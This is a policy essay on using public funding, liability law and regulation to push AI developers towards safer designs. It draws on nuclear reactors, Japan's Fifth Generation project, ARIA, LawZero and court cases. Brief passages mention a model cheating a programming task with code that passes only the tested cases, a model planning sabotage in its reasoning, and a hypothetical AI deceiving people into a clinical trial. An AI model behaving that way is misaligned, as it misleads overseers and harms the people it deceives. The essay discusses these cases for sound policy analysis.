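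The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and it tried two kinds at sea. The *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955, used ordinary water. The *Seawolf* used liquid sodium, which leaked, and the Navy later replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one. Ordinary water therefore did better in a direct comparison for submarines, but no one ran a similar comparison for power stations, where compactness matters much less.

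Light-water reactors moved from submarines to civilian power stations because the design was ready. The American government wanted a civilian nuclear station quickly, and Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes how the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used the type of reactor that Westinghouse was building for submarines. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission then offered them financial help and research support. The commission supported several designs, but the firms that had worked for the Navy already had trained engineers, suppliers and a working product. In the 1960s Westinghouse and General Electric sold complete light-water stations at fixed prices, often at a loss, to win orders from electricity companies.

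Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this history led to lock-in. The Navy's early adoption and heavy development of light-water reactors gave them a long head start, and they were entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. Cowan wrote that light water dominated even though it was considered inferior to other technologies. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* makes the stronger claim that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

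There is strong evidence that the Navy's choice shaped the market, but weaker evidence that a rival design would have done better. Britain persisted with gas cooling for decades, and its second generation of gas-cooled stations was notorious for delays and high costs. Canada's heavy-water reactors did well, but success in one country does not show how the same design would have performed everywhere. Most of the safer reactors that critics had in mind never got past small prototypes.

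Experience also distorts any comparison between an established design and a new one. Suppose the first station of design A costs 1,000, the first of design B costs 900, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next by 10%. After five doublings, A costs

1,000 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 590

If only two stations of design B exist, the second cost 810, so B looks much more expensive than A at 590. If builders had as much experience with B as with A, a B station would cost about 531. An observer can't tell this from the two costs, which would be the same if B were a poor design that would never improve. Comparing a new AI architecture with the transformer raises the same problem, because the transformer has had years of engineering that its rivals have not.

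The Navy paid for a reactor design because it suited submarines, not because it was the best one for power stations, and civilian power companies then adopted it. Military funding could likewise make an AI design cheap and familiar for reasons that have little to do with the safety of civilian users.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The AI would reason from stored facts and rules, using logic programming languages such as Prolog. For example, a system might store the rules "all mammals breathe air" and "whales are mammals", and work out that whales breathe air. Because a large system would have to try many combinations of rules, the project designed computers with hundreds of processors that could try them in parallel.

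Besides faster hardware, the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project hoped for AI that would work out what a user wanted and then do it, with much less need for programming (Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). A central institute, ICOT, led the research with help from Japanese computer companies. It produced five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

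The machines worked, but few people wanted them. In June 1992 the New York Times reported, in an article that Watkins reproduces, that the project had missed many of its goals and not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, said people had once called it reckless and now criticised it for failing to achieve "such grand goals".

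Ordinary processors sold in huge numbers and improved so quickly that specialised machines struggled to stay ahead of them. Logic-based AI also depended on people writing down expert knowledge as rules, which was slow and hard to keep up to date. Later systems learned from data instead. Unlike the supporters of the capsule network, the Fifth Generation project could build hardware to suit its preferred kind of AI, but that hardware could not fix the problems of relying on hand-written rules.

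According to the New York Times article, Japan's willingness to pursue a long-term plan, usually seen as a strength, had become a liability. The article described the same danger in Japan's high-definition television system, which was coming to market after two decades of work just as engineers were switching from analogue to digital.

Some evaluations were more favorable. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the plan itself, because making it brought experts together, built agreement about the future and spread the results through Japanese industry. The project also trained people. Ishikawa counted around 100 young engineers employed on it, while the New York Times article estimated that hundreds or perhaps thousands had gained advanced training. A government could probably have obtained these benefits without committing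 to one architecture.

The light-water reactor had two advantages that the Fifth Generation computers lacked. The Navy was a customer with an urgent need, so it found out early whether the reactor worked in practice. Westinghouse had a commercial reason to take what it learned into the civilian market. Japan's computer companies took part in the Fifth Generation research, but their main business was elsewhere.

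### Two military programmes on safer software

DARPA has funded both interpretability and formal verification. The accuracy chart that Rudin criticised came from its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Some of the programme's teams tried to build models that people could understand, while others added explanations to opaque ones.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the program's results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. The reviewers concluded that no single method worked for every user and purpose.

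Those findings are useful to anyone writing rules about explanations, but the programme did not change which architecture developers chose. It began in the year that Google researchers introduced the transformer. While DARPA's teams worked on tasks such as classifying images and explaining the behaviour of autonomous systems, the leading developers moved to large language models.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) had a clearer technical success. It tested whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hackers. A team of professional attackers first took control of an ordinary small drone. Researchers then rebuilt its critical software with tools that ruled out common security flaws, and proved that one part of the system could not interfere with another. The attackers could no longer take over the drone, even with access to its source code.

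Later tests used a Boeing helicopter. The attackers started with control of a less important part of its computer system, as if they had already broken in, and tried but failed to reach the flight controls. The separation between that part and the flight controls depended on seL4, the verified operating-system core mentioned earlier.

Tests in which skilled people tried to defeat the finished HACMS system are much better evidence than a proof on paper. The result still covers only a narrow kind of harm. The proofs could show that an attacker would be kept away from the controls, but not that a pilot or an AI would fly the helicopter sensibly. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically risen steeply as systems get larger. HACMS showed that the approach worked, but did not make it cheap enough for most software companies.

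### How ARIA changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to reduce that cost through Safeguarded AI, the verification programme that Ammann directs. When ARIA published its plans in early 2024, it had the larger aim of showing that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It wanted this to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions before they take effect. One part of the programme would develop verification tools, and another would train specialised AI to use them.

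In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme. David Dalrymple, who was the programme's director at the time and lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon appear anyway. Applications for the next round of funding were about to close, but he thought ARIA would probably not choose any of the teams. A colleague suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple soon agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the change.

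ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into verification tools and changed its first target from control systems for physical equipment to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where equipment increasingly communicates over the internet. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach had become less likely, and the programme was concentrating on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

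ARIA avoided Japan's mistake of continuing with a plan after the industry had overtaken it. It dropped this part of its programme less than two years after announcing the programme. Its decision also shows that a public programme to improve AI's abilities saves a little time at most if private developers will soon achieve the same improvement.

The new plan depends on the leading developers using ARIA's tools. Dalrymple thinks they will, because they need difficult new tasks for training their models. In an ordinary programming task, a model may cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the cases tested. That fails if the task requires a proof that the code works in every permitted case. ARIA plans to publish the toolkit openly, so a developer could use it without paying or agreeing to change its models' architecture.

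That makes adoption much more likely but limits what it can achieve. Better tools could change the software that AI writes and might make it practical to require proofs for critical systems. They would not stop a company from building a less readable model or connecting an agent to a bank account.

### What LawZero has received

Canada and Germany are backing a more direct attempt to change how AI works. LawZero is using public and private money to develop its goal-free predictor, Scientist AI. The nonprofit's funding has grown quickly:

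| Date | Support | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Donors, at LawZero's launch | US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Total raised by then | More than US$35 million |
| February 2026 | Letter of intent from Canada's government | No figure announced |
| September 2026 | Commitment from Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

The 2025 figures come from *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In February, Canada's AI minister said that the government intended to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero and that the lab wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, whose chips run most of today's transformers.

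LawZero described the funding announced in September as a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, but did not disclose how much either government had paid or when the rest would arrive. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the sum as secured, a stronger claim than LawZero's. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report, gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million (slightly more than C$160 million).

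LawZero plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computers in Canada. Ministers from both countries emphasised technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, and Canada's industry minister also mentioned jobs. These motives may protect the project if governments lose interest in AI safety, but they could also lead it to build whatever would create a competitive national AI industry soonest, including another agent.

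### A few hours of private spending

These sums are tiny beside what the largest technology companies spend. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up the companies' plans for data centres and other long-lived assets. Their combined total is about $83 million an hour. The table assumes exchange rates of about $1.33 to the pound and C$1.40 to the US dollar.

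| Public money | Approximate US dollars | Time for the four companies to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's transfer to verification tools | $24 million | 17 minutes |
| Maximum commitment to LawZero | $215 million | 2.6 hours |
| Fifth Generation project, not adjusted for inflation | $417 million | 5 hours |

The gap in research spending is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the companies spend much of their money on computers that serve existing customers. Trying out an idea also costs far less than selling it to a billion people. A few hundred million dollars could pay for experiments that show whether Scientist AI can match an ordinary model of moderate size. LawZero argues in its safety case that it can, but does not test the claim there.

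Keeping up with the frontier would be much harder for LawZero. If its guardrail has to be as capable as the agent it checks, LawZero would need a new frontier predictor each time developers released a much better agent. Adapting an existing frontier model would be cheaper, but the guardrail would then depend on a model trained in the way Bengio distrusts.

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that small grants would do little to help researchers explain how models reason. A government with C$300 million to spend might therefore learn less by dividing it equally among 30 projects on this question than by choosing a few and paying for the computing power they need.

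### Getting protection first

Supporters of these programmes often appeal to differential technology development, the idea that society should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), distinguishing technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that provide similar benefits with less risk.

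LawZero's guardrail would make existing agents safer, while a finished Scientist AI could replace some of them. ARIA's verified firewall would protect a water system against an AI attacker whatever architecture the attacker used, so it does not depend on persuading OpenAI or a foreign laboratory to change its designs.

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in five years and the defence against it in eight. During the three years between them, there is a 10% chance of a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster is

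1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If public funding brings the defence forward by two years, society is exposed for only one year and the chance falls to 10%. If the research also helps developers and brings the dangerous capability forward by a year, society is exposed for two years and the chance is 19%. The programme still helps, but it loses about half its benefit. If it brought the capability forward by more than two years, it would make matters worse.

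ARIA's tools could have this side effect, since developers may use them to train models that reason better. Training on human preferences is an earlier example. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. It made the models more useful and less likely to produce abuse, but it also attracted a great deal of investment to the field.

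Funders have to ask who else will use a result. For example, a better method for training models to write proofs may make frontier models much more capable, while a verified firewall does little to improve them. When funders are uncertain, they have reason to prefer research with a clear protective use. But uncertainty doesn't justify refusing every project that might help developers, because almost any useful discovery about AI might do so.

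### Where small sums can matter

Public money has the most influence before an industry settles on a design, as Arthur's subsidy example illustrates. A few hundred million dollars would come late to challenge the transformer, but it may still be early enough to influence latent reasoning, which leading developers are not known to have adopted. Funding could also produce ways to monitor latent reasoning models before companies depend on those models, as Delaney and colleagues recommend.

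Public funding can also support work whose benefits private firms cannot sell. A developer has little reason to publish a comparison showing that its own architecture is harder to inspect than a rival's. A public laboratory could train different designs on the same data with the same computing power, then measure their performance and how well outsiders could understand or monitor them. These comparisons might cost too much at frontier scale, but results at several smaller sizes would show whether the capability lost by choosing a safer design grew or shrank as models got larger. Software for public infrastructure is another example, since a water company may not pay for enough protection when neighbouring hospitals and factories would bear much of the damage from an attack.

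Public programmes can also influence the leading developers by making a safer method cheaper. If publicly funded research reduced the computing power required for OpenAI's sparse models to twice that of ordinary models, some hospitals might choose them, and a mandate for narrow uses would become more realistic. Developers would still reject a method that doubled the computing power needed for a general chatbot, unless customers or the law gave them a reason to accept it. They are more likely to adopt tools such as ARIA's, which they may want for their own purposes.

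Officials could use any of these opportunities without picking a winner at the start. A funder could support several designs, pay for a common test and stop projects that no longer had a purpose. The Navy did something similar on a small scale when it sent both water-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors to sea. The test for AI would have to reflect the intended civilian use, since a design that wins a military trial may be wrong for a hospital. Judging by ARIA's decision, the funder should also check before each new payment whether private developers are about to produce the same thing anyway.

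## Would liability push developers towards safer designs?

The threat of lawsuits might make companies use safer designs without officials having to specify one. Public money can pay for developing a safer design, but it can't make companies use it.

Courts can apply two main liability rules. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful, as someone who blasts rock with dynamite would.

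Suppose a safer design costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm it prevents is

$100 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = $90 million a year

so the design is worth adopting. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay for any harm would adopt it, because it would spend $50 million to avoid $90 million in expected damages. Negligence can lead to the same choice. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is due when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. By that formula, a developer that rejected the safer design would be negligent.

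Under strict liability, the developer needs to know these figures to compare the designs, whereas under negligence a court needs to know them to make that comparison after an accident, with help from experts the two sides have hired.

### The reasonable alternative

In negligence cases, courts often overlook a defendant's larger choices and focus on smaller ones. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking that a developer ran the standard tests without questioning its decision to build a system that nobody fully understands. If he is right, negligence liability would have little effect on which architectures developers choose.

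Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He argues that society accepts ordinary driving but has not accepted the release of AI that might behave dangerously in ways its developer cannot predict. In the cases he found, AI developers defended themselves by claiming to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

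Courts can hold a company liable for not using a safer technology, even if its rivals don't use it either. In 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed a weather warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

The law on defective products addresses design more directly. Many states follow, at least in part, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of that law. Under the summary, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests.

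The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* proposes a liability test for AI. A court would consider whether a safer design was feasible when the developer released the system, what it would have cost, how useful it would have been and what new harms it might have caused. The table applies these questions to some designs that advocates favour.

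| Alternative that an injured person might propose | Main difficulty in court |
|---|---|
| A scorecard in place of an opaque tool for one narrow decision | Showing that it is about as accurate |
| An agent that needs approval to spend money | Showing that a person would have refused this payment |
| A model that reasons in readable text | Showing that a monitor would have caught this plan |
| A sparse model like OpenAI's | It needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power |
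| Scientist AI | Nobody has finished building it |

The test therefore favours designs already close to the market. But if LawZero demonstrated a predictor that matched an ordinary model at a similar cost, plaintiffs' lawyers could cite it in every later case where a predictor would have prevented the harm. Developers could not prevent this by refusing to build such a system themselves, whereas opponents of New Jersey's smart-gun law could delay its mandate by keeping smart guns off the market.

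Liability may already be pushing developers to add safeguards. Several now monitor conversations for signs of serious distress. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer without such monitoring, which is readily available, might be liable for a user's suicide that the monitoring could have helped prevent. Monitoring is much cheaper to add than a new architecture, though, so a developer facing such a claim would probably add monitoring and keep the transformer.

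Product liability law also has gaps. According to Ramakrishnan, it would not cover harm from a stolen model or one that a company used only internally. Negligence law could cover both, but it rarely compensates people who have lost only money. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might get nothing from the agent's developer, even if the developer had been careless.

### Evidence that developers would rather not have

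A company that studies the dangers of its product may produce evidence for the people who later sue it. Test results can establish that the product causes a certain harm and that the company knew. That knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation to punish and deter. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits to govern AI, because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

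The incentive to avoid liability could also discourage developers from building models whose reasoning people can read. If a model writes "Let's sabotage" in its reasoning and the company keeps the text, an injured person's lawyers can ask for it. If the model reasons internally, they have much less to find. Ramakrishnan describes a comparable problem with open models. When a criminal uses a model through the developer's own servers, the developer's records may prove which model he used. If he downloads the weights instead, victims may be unable to prove it, so releasing the weights can reduce the developer's legal exposure even though it is the riskier form of release.

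Strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Evidence of carelessness could also still lead to punitive damages.

Courts could instead make opaque systems a greater legal risk for developers. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that developers choose opaque systems when they put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability. When that choice makes unexpected harm more likely, it says, courts should relax the rule that a victim must show the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence without further proof from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. Under either rule, a developer with readable records could draw on more evidence in its defense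 than one without them.

LawAI's argument is strongest where a more interpretable model could have done the same task. No frontier model is fully interpretable, so a frontier developer can reply that its only alternative was not to build the model. Much of the dispute would then return to whether a reasonable alternative existed.

### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the first example could pay at most $20 billion, the safer design would reduce its expected liability by only

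$20 billion × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000) = $18 million a year

The developer would have to spend $50 million on the safer design to save $18 million in expected liability, so it would keep the more dangerous one, even though switching would benefit society by $40 million a year. Under strict liability, the safer design would be worth buying only if the developer could pay at least about $56 billion in damages.

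A negligence rule may work slightly better, because a developer that takes enough care is not liable at all. In this example, adopting the safer design would save the developer the whole $20 million it expected to pay, which is still too little. Ramakrishnan gives a case where the difference matters more. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns follow from his figures.

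| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected payout under strict liability | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures. If courts instead applied negligence and accepted the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for those measures and nothing in damages, which is cheaper than the basic option. But if courts accepted only the comprehensive measures, the developer would go back to the basic ones and risk losing everything. The comprehensive measures are best for society, so negligence improves the outcome here but doesn't achieve the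 best one. Real juries are less predictable than this, and Ramakrishnan expects each extra precaution to improve a developer's chances in court somewhat.

He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue to its executives that better testing will protect the company in court. They can't make that argument under strict liability if the harm would bankrupt the company anyway.

### Weil's near misses

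Weil's answer to the insolvency problem is to charge developers for disasters that nearly happened. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also decides that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

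0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each of the 100 people would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

That award is 200 times the ordinary compensation. Weil acknowledges that judges dislike such high multiples, partly because of the constitutional right to due process. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Legislators could remove that requirement, but not the limits that due process places on the size of awards.

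The calculation also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. At 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil calls this a formidable problem but replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate. A jury would at least make its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to decide beforehand.

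There must also be enough near misses. Weil calculates that if 1,000 occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure. If only ten occur, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The developer with $20 billion could pay at most a fifth of the cost of a $100 billion disaster after each near miss, so it would need to expect at least five near misses for every such disaster.

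Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a company could train a model not to deceive people in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive them when more was at stake. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the punitive damages largely on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a developer would save the most money by fixing a fault that contributes to both. To judge how closely they are linked, a court would need to understand why the model failed, which is hard when the model is opaque.

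Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer with neither an insurer nor enough capital of its own could not release its model. If the developer in the first example had to insure against the whole $100 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year for the dangerous design and $10 million for the safer one. Switching would save the developer $90 million a year, so it would switch.

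But the insurer would have to tell a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk without waiting centuries for accidents. Weil says insurers and regulators would both need better ways to test models. Until they have them, an insurer might charge the same for both designs, and the requirement would then make AI more expensive without favouring the safer design.

### Aguirre's safe harbours

Aguirre's scheme, in *Keep the Future Human*, comes closer to regulating design. It would apply strict liability to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once. This liability would also be joint and several, so victims could recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible. If a start-up built a harmful agent on a large developer's model and then went bankrupt, the developer could have to pay the start-up's share. Executives and board members would be personally liable for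 gross negligence, and in the worst cases could face criminal charges.

A developer could return to ordinary negligence rules by qualifying for an exemption, which Aguirre calls a safe harbour. He lists five:

- the system used little computing power, at least ten times less than his proposed caps;
- it is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks;
- it is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks;
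- it is passive, meaning it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after "modest modification";
- it is provably safe, or a risk analysis finds that the expected harm is negligible.

For most of these, the developer would submit a safety case to an agency or an approved auditor. The first would require only credible estimates of computing power.

A predictor with published weights would probably not count as passive under the condition about modification, since a short program can turn it into an agent. A predictor that stayed on its developer's servers, behind a guardrail, might count. The scheme gives LawZero's design a legal advantage and its developer a reason to keep control of it. Interpretable models get no such advantage. An opaque transformer could qualify as narrow, while an interpretable agent that was general, autonomous and highly capable would qualify only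 if it could be shown to be safe.

Aguirre expects the threat of personal liability to stop companies from building fully general agents until they can make them trustworthy. Such liability also partly solves the insolvency problem, because executives could still be prosecuted if the company went bankrupt. But it applies only to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so an executive who approved a dangerous design after the usual tests might face little risk of prosecution. Aguirre would therefore also let judges order a developer to stop activities that clearly endangered the public.

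Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it penalises developers of useful systems for what other people do with them. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses his new skills to steal cryptocurrency. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it receives only part of the benefit from everyone else who learned to program. The developer might then withdraw the tutor. Weil replies that governments can subsidise uses of AI that benefit the public directly, instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

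Others would give legal protection to developers who meet a standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The Center for Humane Technology proposes a weaker protection, under which courts would presume that a developer who tested its system and disclosed the results had acted reasonably, but victims could still prove otherwise.

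Either bargain could favour a safer architecture if the standard included, for example, a test of how well monitors catch a model's misbehaviour. But once a developer qualified, it would have less reason to improve, as happened with scrubbers that removed exactly 90% of the sulphur dioxide.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, which removes some of the legal advantage of an opaque design.

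The existence of a better design matters less under the directive than under American law. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not merely because a better one is on the market. Companies can generally also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it after an attack by another developer's agents.

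In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue over careless uses of AI. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on negligence therefore still depend on each country's law.

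In the United States, negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a teenager had used before he killed himself. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four others, so no higher court will decide in those cases whether software is a product.

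The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed.

Legislators have mostly followed these cases. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and bills in Michigan and Florida proposed similar rights for children. Another California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. These measures give developers reasons to add age checks and better safeguards for children, but few to change their models' architecture.

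### Does liability discourage innovation?

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' research spending and new products with the cost of liability in their industries. At low and moderate costs, more liability went with more innovation. The drop in innovation that companies often warn lawsuits will cause appeared only at very high costs. At the average level, liability raised the share of sales that companies spent on research by about 15%, probably because companies redesign their products to avoid being sued.

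That finding gives some support to raising liability for AI from a low level. But the data are from the early 1980s, when manufacturers could usually estimate their losses from past accidents. Developers of frontier AI cannot estimate their losses this way for a catastrophe that has never happened.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that liability harmed innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in them. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by restricting sales of materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants then fell by about a third relative to patenting of other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly.

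DuPont earned very little from selling Teflon for implants, so it lost little by leaving the market. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most claims over implants. Joint and several liability could put an AI developer in a position similar to DuPont's. If a small medical company built a diagnostic tool on a large developer's model, the developer might earn a few thousand dollars and risk paying for every misdiagnosis. The developer might refuse to sell to medical companies, including those building the narrow tools that Aguirre wants to encourage.

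Both studies measure how much companies innovate, but not whether they move towards safer designs. Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) comes closer to measuring that. In late 2009, news reports revealed that some American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Companies then developed more technologies for reducing radiation. Public alarm, as well as any fear of lawsuits, put pressure on them, and hospitals can compare scanners' radiation doses in a standard unit before buying.

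## Could a regulator know which design is safer?

A regulator choosing between AI designs has no standard measure of risk like the radiation dose from a CT scanner. It would have to get evidence from the companies that build the systems, judge how far that evidence applies to systems nobody has built yet, and decide whether it was sure enough to act.

### Knowledge that stays with the engineers

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can collect all the knowledge it would need to plan an economy. Much of that knowledge consists of temporary local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. But he accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose the experts.

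Much of what developers now know about the safety of AI designs is closer to Hayek's local facts than to settled science, so a regulator may not be able to acquire it just by hiring experts. Orgad and colleagues write that architectures improve largely through trial and error, and that a successful change may not work at a larger scale or in another field. An engineer who has watched a dozen training runs fail may know things about a design that she has never written down.

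Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the people with local knowledge and let prices coordinate them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. AI safety has no such price, because developers don't pay for the risks they impose on outsiders unless the law makes them. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that officials can pick the safer design, but it gives little reason to expect that developers will pick it.

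### What companies let outsiders see

One way to learn what engineers know is to have outsiders work among them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as an employee, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

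Accounts differ on whether METR may learn about Anthropic's architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may not share architectural details with METR's team. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, instead says Anthropic can remove such details from METR's publications. Either way, a regulator could not rely on those publications to compare Anthropic's architecture with a rival's.

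Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

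Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Both had worked on the 2025 position paper about readable reasoning. OpenAI disputes their account and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak up.

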